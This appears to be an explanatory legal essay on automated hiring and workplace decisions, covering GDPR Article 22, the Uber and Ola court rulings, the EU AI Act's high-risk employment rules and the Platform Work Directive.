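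A company cannot refuse to explain an automated decision just by invoking trade secrets. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. The CJEU held that Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would reveal a business secret.

For the shop manager, an adequate explanation might be that two more years of managing staff would have lifted her score above the cut-off. The vendor could find this out by rescoring her application with only that fact changed. It could also change the year she left school and see whether the score rose, which would help answer her question about age. This method is less dependable with a language model, which may give the same text different scores. Asking the model to write its reasons would be no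 substitute, because a plausible account written afterwards may not describe how the score was produced.

### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

These rights to an explanation are worth little if the company can show that a person made the decision. The best-known dispute involves the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. A group of London drivers, supported by their union, wanted to know how the companies' software matched them with passengers, calculated fares and estimated how likely it was that they were committing fraud. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola.

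In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) explains that the court limited the right to an explanation to decisions covered by Article 22. The drivers therefore had to show that software alone had made the decisions.

One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber described a two-stage process. Software called ERAF looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the team worked in Kraków.

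The district court had accepted Uber's account in 2021. EU Law Analysis (2021) connects this to Dutch civil procedure, in which uncontested statements carry special weight. The appeal court examined the account more closely and reversed the result for three of the four drivers. Turner (2023), a barrister who had assisted the drivers' lawyer, quotes the appeal court's finding that the human reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

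Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. Uber also offered no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a driver after a temporary block and basing its decision on that conversation. Its protocols required employees to investigate, but this did not prove that they had. In practice, this put the burden on Uber to substantiate its claim, which seems fair because the drivers could not see what happened in Kraków.

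The remaining driver lost. Uber said, without contradiction, that it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found human intervention sufficiently plausible. The difference in outcome gives companies a clear incentive to interview people first. But an interview is evidence only that someone listened to the driver. If the interviewer had no power to keep the account open, or had already decided to close it, the driver was no better off than the other three.

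The drivers did better on other claims. According to Metikoš, the court granted most of their requests about matching, pricing and fraud scores but refused one driver's. Since it had confined the right to Article 22 decisions, it must have thought that routine management by software could affect drivers significantly. Software that allocates every ride largely determines a driver's income, even though a single ride is worth little. UK Human Rights Blog (2021) describes an earlier ruling in which the district court ordered Ola to be more open about the data behind suspensions and wage penalties.

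The companies had to disclose the main factors and their weights at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. They argued that this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that they could provide partial information and that withholding everything was disproportionate. The CJEU took a similar position two years later. Uber still did not comply for two drivers, one from Portugal and one from the UK. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

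Metikoš objects that the court's reading leaves out decisions in which a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for an explanation even though the decision was not fully automated. SCHUFA, decided six months after his commentary, covers some of these cases by treating an influential score as a decision in itself. This reasoning applies less clearly when one company both calculates the score and acts on it, as Uber did, because the CJEU was concerned about a person caught between two companies, and that problem does not arise when one company holds all the information.

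### A fine of €825 million

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL says it found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and when it permanently removed drivers for low ratings. The Kraków cases concerned whether a review was genuine, while CNIL alleges that no review took place at Uber. The regulator also treats temporary suspensions as significant, because a suspended driver earns nothing from Uber.

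Uber disputes the findings. In a Reuters report carried by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands data protection authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*, the company says that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it never closed accounts permanently without human review. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, published in October, Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. The fine shows how seriously regulators now take Article 22, but no court has yet confirmed their account of the facts.

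### What makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful

The EU regulators' guidelines require human review to be more than a token gesture. As Metikoš summarises them, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022) quote another passage, under which a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews the process and takes other factors into account in the final decision. Together, the guidelines and the Amsterdam rulings suggest four things to look for.

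| Requirement | Evidence that would support it | The recruiter's approval of the overnight rejections |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The reviewer can reverse a result without needing special permission. | He could probably change an application's status. |
| Information | The reviewer sees the application, the reasons for the score and relevant facts that the software lacked. | The applications were available, but he opened none. |
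| Time | The reviewer has long enough to consider each case. | He approved the whole list with one click. |
| A real chance of a different outcome | Reviewers sometimes reverse results, and what the affected person says can matter. | Nobody expected him to reverse anything. |

The guidelines do not list time as a separate requirement, but a reviewer needs it to meet the others. If the software rejected 240 people overnight, reviewing each rejection for two minutes would take the recruiter eight hours. An employer that allows ten minutes for the whole list has effectively decided that nobody will review it, whatever its written policy.

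Reversal rates need more careful interpretation. If recruiters reverse none of 5,000 rejections, they may be approving the software's decisions without checking them, or the software may be rejecting only people without a required licence. Having someone read a sample of the rejected applications without seeing the score would help to distinguish these explanations. Occasional reversals are not conclusive either, because a company could instruct its staff to change one result in every hundred. Meeting all four requirements would also not guarantee that reviewers catch errors. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do, since this cannot be determined from the text of the GDPR.

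The recruiter's click almost certainly fails the test. He had the authority to intervene, but he considered no information, spent no time on individual cases and was not expected to change anything. The rejection was therefore an automated decision, so the retailer needs one of the exceptions. Even if it can rely on the contract exception because of the number of applications, it must offer the applicant a human review, hear her side and let her contest the result. It should also have told her in advance that these decisions were automated.

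The case would be less clear if the recruiter had opened each application, read it for a minute and then followed the score in nearly every case. Under the guidelines, this might be enough human involvement if he really considered other factors. Under SCHUFA, the score might still count as a decision because it played the determining role. The retailer would have a good argument that SCHUFA covers only scores that one company sends to another, particularly if its vendor is merely a processor. The applicant could answer that people need the same protection from a score whether it comes from outside the company or inside it.

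The applicant's age claim in the United States requires evidence about many applicants, whereas Article 22 requires her to show only how the retailer decided about her. Article 22 entitles her to an explanation and a review of the decision, but not to the job. She would still need discrimination law to complain that the score disadvantaged older people.

### The EU proposal to rewrite Article 22

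In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The new text would replace the "right not to be subject" with a list of situations in which organisations may automate significant decisions. These would be much the same as today's exceptions. The main practical change is that automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision.

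The Commission justifies its proposal on grounds of legal certainty. On a strict reading of the current text, a bank that approves small loans online within seconds may be breaking the law merely because an employee could have done the work in a day. Many customers would prefer the quick answer, and they would keep the right to ask for a human review. Employers could use the same argument. The retailer would no longer have to show that its staff had too many applications to read, though it would still have to connect the automation to a contract it might enter into.

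Civil-liberties groups oppose the change for that reason. Liberties argues that it would reduce people's ability to object to machine decisions about matters such as jobs, and cites the Dutch welfare scandal, in which automated systems contributed to serious injustice. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls Article 22 one of the GDPR's key safeguards. Human review on request is a poor replacement for human judgement at the outset if most people never ask for it. A rejected applicant may not know that software was involved, and the retailer may have filled the job by the time somebody reconsiders her application.

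The critics appear to have persuaded many governments. EDRi reported in March 2026 that the rewrite was missing from a first compromise draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate. Supporters of the wider reform were disappointed, and Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June that the Council seemed likely to deliver less than the Commission had proposed. iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus* reported the same month that the Council planned to vote on its negotiating position on 26 June, while the Parliament was still preparing its own and expected an impact study in October. The Commission's version could return during negotiations, but the existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and Council agree on a text.

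### The looser British rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with less restrictive provisions that took effect in February 2026. They keep the general ban only for significant decisions based on sensitive data. For other decisions, an organisation can rely on almost any of the law's grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It must tell people about the decision, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result.

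The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depended on profiling. Ministers can make further regulations about what counts as meaningful. The recruiter's click would probably still not count as meaningful involvement, but the retailer would not need to prove that the automated decision was necessary or obtain consent. It would have to provide the safeguards and justify its interest in fast screening against the applicants' interests.

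The best argument for the British approach is that a strict ban encourages sham human review. A company that may not automate a decision can hire somebody to approve whatever the software produces, and the affected person then loses the right to an explanation as well. If automation is lawful, the company has less reason to pay for a symbolic reviewer, but it still has some, because it can avoid the safeguards by claiming meaningful human involvement.

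Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, which concerns the drivers' data rights despite its title, warned that an earlier British bill would probably strip workers of the protections the Amsterdam court had upheld. That bill lapsed before the 2024 election, but the 2025 act took a similar approach to automated decisions. A London driver can still demand that a person reconsider a deactivation, but now only after losing access to the work, and Uber no longer needs an exception to let software make the decision. Separate EU rules for platform workers go further than the GDPR but do not apply in London.

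## The EU AI Act's rules for AI in employment

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what they are for. Software that ranks job applicants is "high-risk" whether it rejects people by itself or only advises a recruiter. A company can keep a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR by making sure that a person really makes it, but doing so changes much less under the AI Act.

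High-risk software is legal, but the companies behind it must meet a long list of duties. These duties will apply to employment software from 2 December 2027, because EU legislators postponed them by 16 months in July 2026.

The Act divides duties by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. In the case of the rejected shop manager, the software vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. Neither role depends on whether anybody calls the software a tool or an agent. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "varying levels of autonomy" and covers systems that produce recommendations as well as decisions.

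### Which employment software is high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which particular uses of AI are high-risk. Point 4 covers employment, including self-employed people who depend on platforms for work, and has two parts:

- **Recruitment and selection:** placing targeted job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.
- **Managing people at work:** making decisions that affect working terms, promotion or termination, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance and behaviour.

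The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets this list. The guidelines are not binding, but national regulators will probably start from them. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

In the Commission's view, software stays on the list when a human reviewer is added, because its purpose is the same. The "decisions" in point 4 include those a manager formally makes while relying significantly on the software's output. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a vacancy and rates candidates "high fit" or "low fit" for recruiters, who can override it. Workday's disputed Candidate Skills Match feature sounds very similar. Workday's argument in the American case,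 that its customers make the decisions, would not take the feature off the list.

The rules for managing workers have clearer limits. A scheduling system is high-risk if it gives the best shifts to workers with high ratings and fewer shifts to those who decline offers, but generally not if it assigns work by availability, distance or possession of a forklift permit. A system that warns a worker about a mislabelled parcel also falls outside the high-risk list if it alerts only the worker, not the employer.

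The Act does not cover some simple software. A spreadsheet formula that removes everyone over 40 infers nothing, so it is not an AI system under the Act. An employer that used it would break discrimination law but not the AI Act.

### The exemption for minor tasks, and why profiling cancels it

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt software on the list if it has little influence on the outcome. The software must perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect patterns in past human decisions without replacing them, or do preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission interprets these conditions narrowly in its examples.

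| What the software does | Commission's draft classification |
|---|---|
| Schedules interviews around people's calendars | Exempt |
| Checks a candidate's professional accreditation against an official register | Exempt |
| Organises information from CVs in a searchable database | Exempt |
| Writes a job description from a recruiter's list of tasks and required skills | Exempt |
| Writes a job description and chooses the required skills itself | High-risk |
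| Scores interview answers and ranks the candidates | High-risk |
| Suggests changes to a candidate's own CV, for the candidate only | Outside the list |

Software on the list never qualifies for the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Software that scores applicants does this, so its vendor cannot claim the exemption by arguing that the score was only one factor or that recruiters often ignored it. EU regulators thus avoid the job-by-job dispute that Workday wants in the American court.

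The rule protects recruiters as well as applicants. Software that looks for bias in anonymised records of past hiring can be exempt, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the personal characteristics of individual recruiters.

Providers decide for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must document their reasoning and register each exempt system in an EU database, where an employer can check the entry before buying. The Commission proposed abolishing the registration requirement, but Cooley (2026) reports that the Parliament and the Council kept it in simplified form. A regulator can overrule a provider's assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

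### A copilot and an AI recruiter

Suppose one vendor sells a "copilot" that suggests the 20 best applicants to a recruiter, and another sells an "AI recruiter" that invites the same 20 people to interview. Both products evaluate candidates, so both are high-risk. Neither vendor could change this by renaming its product or adding a button for human approval. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, warns employers that the same applies to tools that materially influence a decision a person formally makes.

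Article 14 requires vendors to provide for human oversight that matches a system's risks, autonomy and context, so the AI recruiter, which is more autonomous than the copilot, would probably need stronger controls.

Marketing affects classification more directly than the choice between "copilot" and "recruiter" does. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation, so a vendor that promises to screen applicants has more or less classified its own product. Judge Lin, by contrast, consulted Workday's website to test what the company had told her in court.

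### What the provider must do

The provider has most of the duties and must meet them before selling the system. It must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them throughout the system's life. For hiring software, the obvious risk is discrimination. The data used to train and test the system must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must examine it for bias.

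This is difficult for a vendor that builds on another company's language model, because it cannot inspect the model's training text. Its best evidence probably comes from its own tests, such as submitting pairs of applications that differ only in graduation year. The Act also requires a written agreement in which the model's supplier commits to giving the vendor the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 amendments added fines for companies that neglect this requirement.

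The system must automatically log events while it operates, so that someone can later trace what happened. Its instructions must explain to the employer how accurate it is and what its limitations are. Under Article 14, the vendor must also design the system so that the person overseeing it can:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
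- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

A tool that showed recruiters a score without the reasons for it or the application would be unlikely to meet this standard. Experiments on human reviewers suggest that even good design may not make oversight effective.

Finally, the provider checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and registers the system. No outside body has to approve employment software first. Regulators can demand the paperwork later, and a breach of these duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

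### What the employer must do

Article 26 contains most of the employer's duties. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend its use if the system appears to endanger people's rights, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

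The list of what overseers need does not mention time, and neither do the guidelines on Article 22. But an employer that rushes its reviewers is hardly giving them the "support" that the list does require.

Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. A separate provision, which also covers job applicants, requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. An employer must therefore disclose a system that only advises its recruiters, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not normally require.

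Public employers must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system. Most private employers do not have to, although the GDPR may require a similar assessment.

### What an affected person can demand

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk system. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

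Article 86 largely closes the gap that Metikoš criticised in the GDPR. An applicant would keep the right to an explanation as long as the recruiter relied on the score, even if the recruiter also read the application carefully. However, the applicant has to ask the employer, which may know as little about the vendor's calculation as the banks knew about SCHUFA's.

Anyone who suspects a breach can also complain to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Equality bodies can obtain documentation through that authority, including a provider's bias tests if it kept records of them. In Mobley's case, the magistrate judge held that such tests were privileged. A company would find it harder to withhold documentation from an equality body if it had to keep that documentation for a regulator, though the applicant might still not see it.

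The Act gives victims no right to damages. A regulator can fine the provider or the employer, but someone who has lost a job or money because of an AI system has to claim compensation under other laws, such as those on discrimination or defective products.

### A ban that oversight cannot lift

Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, regardless of safeguards, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission applies the ban to job candidates as well as employees. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

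The ban covers inferring emotions from biometric data. In the Commission's view, this data includes facial expressions, posture and the way somebody types, but not the content of what they write. Software that rates a candidate's enthusiasm from a video of their face is therefore illegal, while software that rates it from a cover letter is probably only high-risk, even though it may be no more accurate.

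### When an employer becomes a provider

An employer can take on the provider's duties without writing any software. Article 25 transfers them to a company that does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system;
- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

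The retailer in the hypothetical case remains a deployer if it only sets a cut-off score that the vendor's software lets customers choose. It may become the provider if it rewrites the scoring instructions in a way the vendor did not plan for. Putting its own logo on the software would also make it the provider, unless its contract with the vendor allocates the duties differently.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, cooperation includes providing enough technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. The original provider has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

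### General-purpose agents that end up hiring people

The third way of becoming a provider matters most for AI agents. Suppose that, instead of using specialist software, the retailer gives a general-purpose AI agent access to its email and calendar and tells it to find a shop manager. The agent reads the applications, ranks them, sends rejections and books interviews. Its developer may have intended it for travel bookings and expense reports.

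Under the Commission's draft, an AI agent's intended purpose includes hiring if the developer advertised it as suitable for almost anything and did not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The developer is then the provider of a high-risk system, and the retailer is a deployer. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the developer's examples or advertising promote them. DLA Piper (2026) describes the rule as effectively a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers openly advertise uses in recruitment.

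If the developer clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the retailer changed the AI agent's purpose and probably became the provider. It would then have to produce the risk management, documentation and testing for software it did not build. Because the exclusion was clear, the developer would not have to help. This is harsh on a small employer, but the developer warned it, and specialist products exist. A developer that gave no warning has a weaker case for passing on the burden.

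The presumption may be too broad in other cases. Few people use a general assistant mainly for recruitment, yet its developer could face the full set of duties for not ruling out hiring. The developer can avoid this by consistently excluding hiring, but would lose the customers who want the assistant for that purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify when merely using a system in a new way counts as changing its purpose.

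An intended purpose also requires somebody to have decided in advance what the system is for. An AI agent told to tidy a shared inbox might sort the job applications it finds there by how promising they look. Neither the developer nor the retailer chose that use. The draft would make it easier to attribute the use to the developer if it was feasible and foreseeable and the developer had not excluded it, but a regulator would first have to discover it.

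The Commission is stricter with systems made of several parts. It would assess the combination as a single system, and it expressly includes AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose. A vendor should therefore not be able to gain an exemption by claiming that one component only extracts text, another only arranges documents and a third only books interviews. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, by contrast, describing an AI system as separate components did shift blame.

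The 2026 amendments name "Agentic AI" in a list of codes describing the expertise of outside certifiers, but these certifiers do not normally assess employment software. The supplier's identity matters more in practice because it affects who supervises the AI agent. The Commission's AI Office generally supervises an agent sold by the company that trained the underlying model, while a national regulator supervises one that an independent vendor built on another company's model.

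### The delay and what else changed

The amendments came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, softened on 27 July 2026 |
| Duty to make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot that interviews candidates | 2 August 2026 |
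| High-risk duties for employment software | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Legislators justified the delay by pointing out that the technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their regulators. Companies would have had to prove compliance without finished benchmarks, at a higher cost than expected. The Commission had proposed a deadline that depended on when it declared the standards ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), both the Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. The Slovenian regulator AKOS reports in *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted* that the EU institutions describe the result as simplification without deregulation.

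The case against the delay is that applicants and workers must wait longer for protection because others were late. The Commission missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on high-risk systems. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the draft arrived in the same week as the later deadlines. The missing standards also do not justify the whole postponement. A vendor may need a standard to test for accuracy, but an employer doesn't need one to tell applicants that it uses AI or to train the recruiter who checks the results. Supporters of the delay could answer that employers rely on the vendor's classification and instructions. That is perhaps a reason to delay the training duty, but a weaker reason to delay the notice to applicants.

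Software already on the market may stay exempt from the new duties for much longer. If a provider lawfully sells one copy of a system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting those duties until it significantly changes the design. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reads the rule the same way. A private employer could therefore buy an old design in 2029 and have no high-risk duties. Vendors update their products often, which should limit the exemption, but the exemption also gives them a reason to leave hiring software on an outdated model.

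The delay also affects Article 86. That article formally took effect in August 2026 because it is outside the postponed part of the Act. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes employment software high-risk does not apply until December 2027. An applicant's demand for an explanation under Article 86 would probably fail today.

The Act originally required employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Employers must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies entirely. Lewis Silkin (2026) points out that the stricter requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems remain.

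Employers may now also use sensitive data to detect and correct bias in AI systems, but only when strictly necessary and with safeguards. They are not required to look for bias. The change would make little difference to the rejected shop manager, because age is not among the GDPR's sensitive categories, so the retailer could already have tested for age bias under the ordinary data protection rules.

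### The shop manager after December 2027

Suppose the retailer is in the EU and rejects the shop manager in January 2028. Whether the high-risk duties apply depends first on when the vendor first sold this design. If that was before 2 December 2027 and the vendor has not significantly changed the design since, neither company has high-risk duties and Article 86 probably does not help her. If the vendor has since replaced the underlying language model, that change is probably significant enough for the duties to apply.

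In that case, the software is high-risk because it scores applicants, and the recruiter's click does not change that. Article 14 requires a design that people can effectively oversee, so the vendor would have to justify a screen that lets a recruiter approve every rejection at once. The retailer would have to show that it trained the recruiter and supported him in disagreeing with the software. The recruiter is neither a provider nor a deployer, so the Act does not fine him for clicking. The model's developer has its own duties for general-purpose models, and must agree to give the vendor the information it needs.

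The retailer should have told the applicant that it used AI to help decide on her application. She could ask what part the score played and the main reasons for her rejection, and the retailer would probably have to get some of the answer from the vendor. If the explanation suggested that her age had counted against her, she could complain to the regulator or approach an equality body. A fine from the regulator would not compensate her or get her an interview, so she would still have to bring a discrimination claim, with the explanation as evidence.

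## Algorithmic management and labour law

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor, rate, pay or discipline workers. The companies behind delivery and ride-hailing apps, usually called platforms, rely on it heavily, and their workers brought many of the leading cases.

In data protection cases, companies said their staff made the decisions, but in labour cases platforms denied that they managed anyone. They described themselves as neutral intermediaries whose apps helped self-employed couriers and drivers find customers. This is a form of tool framing in which the worker uses the tool. This framing can save a platform a great deal of money, because employees are generally entitled to a minimum wage, paid leave and sick pay. In most countries, whether somebody is an employee depends largely on how far the company controls the work, so judges had to ask whether platforms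 were using their apps to control workers.

### Whose tool is the app?

In September 2020 the Spanish Supreme Court decided the case of a courier for the delivery company Glovo. He used his own motorbike and phone, chose his own hours and could turn down orders. A Madrid court had accepted that he was self-employed. Glovo argued that it merely connected shops, customers and couriers.

The Spanish Supreme Court looked at how Glovo's couriers got their hours. Glovo's software gave each courier a score out of five, based on customer ratings, efficiency on recent orders and work at the busiest times. A courier who missed a booked slot without a good reason lost 0.3 points. Couriers with the highest scores picked their slots first, so one who avoided busy evenings soon had to choose from the hours others had left. The judges also thought the motorbike and phone mattered less than the app, which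 Glovo owned and nobody could do the work without. They held that Glovo ran a delivery business and employed the courier. As Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, the Spanish authorities are now seeking about €450 million from Glovo in contributions and fines.

The UK Supreme Court reached a similar conclusion in *Uber BV v Aslam* in February 2021. Uber's more elaborate argument was that its London company accepted rides as the drivers' legal agent, and that each driver then made a contract with the passenger. Lord Leggatt, writing for a unanimous court, found no factual basis for this. He also refused to start from the written contracts, because Uber had drafted them and Parliament had created the minimum wage to protect people who cannot negotiate their terms.

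The judges looked instead at what Uber did. It set the fares, restricted contact between drivers and passengers, monitored how many requests each driver accepted, and logged off those who declined too many. Passengers rated drivers, and a driver whose average stayed too low could lose access to the app. In an ordinary marketplace, ratings help buyers choose a seller, but Uber's passengers did not choose their drivers. Uber used the ratings to manage performance. The court treated the app as a means of controlling the drivers and classified them as "workers", a British category between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

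Control through an app does not always make somebody a worker. In November 2023 the UK Supreme Court held that Deliveroo's British riders had no employment relationship with the company for the purposes of collective bargaining, mainly because they could send almost anyone else to make a delivery in their place. A company that gives up control over who does the work can therefore keep much of its control over how software assigns that work without entering into such a relationship.

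### A ranking that ignored reasons

Three Italian unions challenged Deliveroo's booking software itself, regardless of the riders' employment status. Deliveroo let riders in Italy book the following week's sessions on Mondays, in three groups, at 11 a.m., 3 p.m. and 5 p.m., and the best sessions had usually gone by 5 p.m. It assigned riders to groups based on how often they failed to show up for a booked session or cancelled it with less than 24 hours' notice, and how often they worked at peak times on weekend evenings.

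On 31 December 2020 a court in Bologna held that Deliveroo's system for ranking riders was indirectly discriminatory because it penalised them for exercising the right to strike. Indirect discrimination is the European counterpart of disparate impact. The software gave riders who missed a session the same low ranking whether they had overslept or joined a strike. Deliveroo argued that anti-discrimination law did not protect self-employed riders, but the court applied it regardless of their status.

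The judge described the system as blind to the reasons for an absence and held that Deliveroo had chosen to make it so. The company already made exceptions for riders injured during the previous session and for faults in the app, so it could take reasons into account. It also did not explain to the court exactly how the software calculated the statistics, which counted against it, much as Uber's vagueness about its reviewers did in Amsterdam. Deliveroo had stopped using the system by then, but it still had to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling.

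A defendant could describe the same facts differently, saying that the software ranked riders by a neutral rule and that nobody at the company knew who was on strike. The Bologna ruling treats that ignorance as part of the wrong, which seems right because the company decided what the software would record. But a remedy that required riders to prove they were on strike to keep their ranking would give the platform a list of strikers. It would be safer to let riders declare a protected reason without saying which one, or to stop penalising cancellations altogether.

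### The Foodinho decisions

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has twice fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian subsidiary. The first fine, in June 2021, was €2.6 million. Foodinho's software could exclude riders from work based on their scores, and the company had not properly explained this to them. It gave them no procedure for asking a person to reconsider the result, and it had not checked whether the scores were accurate or whether customers' ratings might be biased.

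The Garante opened another investigation into Foodinho after a young rider died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 and the company then closed his account, with an automated message, for breaking its terms. In November 2024 the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million. It found that the company still assigned slots and orders automatically without adequate safeguards and had used facial recognition unlawfully. The app had also sent riders' locations to other companies, sometimes when they were not working. The Garante banned further use of the riders' biometric data and ordered Foodinho to rewrite its deactivation messages.

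The Garante did not have to decide whether the riders were employees, because data protection law covers anyone whose data a company uses. The Garante could act faster than a labour court on some points, but it could not give the riders sick pay or a minimum wage.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The EU combined the two approaches in Directive 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive. A directive sets results that each member state must achieve through its own laws, a step called transposition. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, about 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that companies wrongly classify one in five of them as independent contractors. *Zero for 27* (2026), a Thoughts of European blog post on the slow transposition, notes that no government voted against the directive in October 2024 and only Germany abstained.

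Its best-known provision presumes that a worker is an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The Commission originally proposed five signs of control, any two of which would trigger the presumption. The final text leaves the test to national law and practice, so the same courier might benefit from the presumption in one country but not in another. The worker first has to produce some facts indicating control. Many of those facts are inside the platform's software, so the directive's transparency rules also serve as a source of evidence about employment status.

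The rules on software cover self-employed people as well as employees. Platforms may not use automated systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
- collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether somebody will exercise a fundamental right, such as joining a union;
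- infer characteristics such as ethnic origin, migration status, health or union membership;
- identify somebody by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's.

The ban on collecting data outside work addresses the location tracking that the Garante found at Foodinho. Despite the ban on biometric identification, a platform can probably compare a courier's selfie with the photograph in the courier's own file.

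Platforms must also tell workers and their representatives which automated systems they use and what these take into account. At least every two years, they must evaluate how decisions that the software makes or supports affect people, with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform has to change the system or stop using it. Like the AI Act, the directive requires the people who oversee the software to have competence, training and authority. It also forbids platforms to dismiss or punish them for overriding the software, which responds to the worry that a reviewer who often disagrees with it may look like a poor employee.

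Under the EU Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive has no exceptions for contracts or consent. The worker must receive written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also request a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation.

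Employers have a reasonable argument against requiring a person for every suspension. If a passenger reports an assault at 2 a.m., or a driver's account appears stolen, software can block the account at once. Under the directive, a platform that wants to act then needs someone on duty. But large platforms can afford this, and mistakes seriously harm the people they affect. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third reported that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. The platforms later cleared nearly half of those workers of wrongdoing.

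The directive does not specify how long the person must spend on a decision, so the symbolic review seen in the Amsterdam cases could recur.

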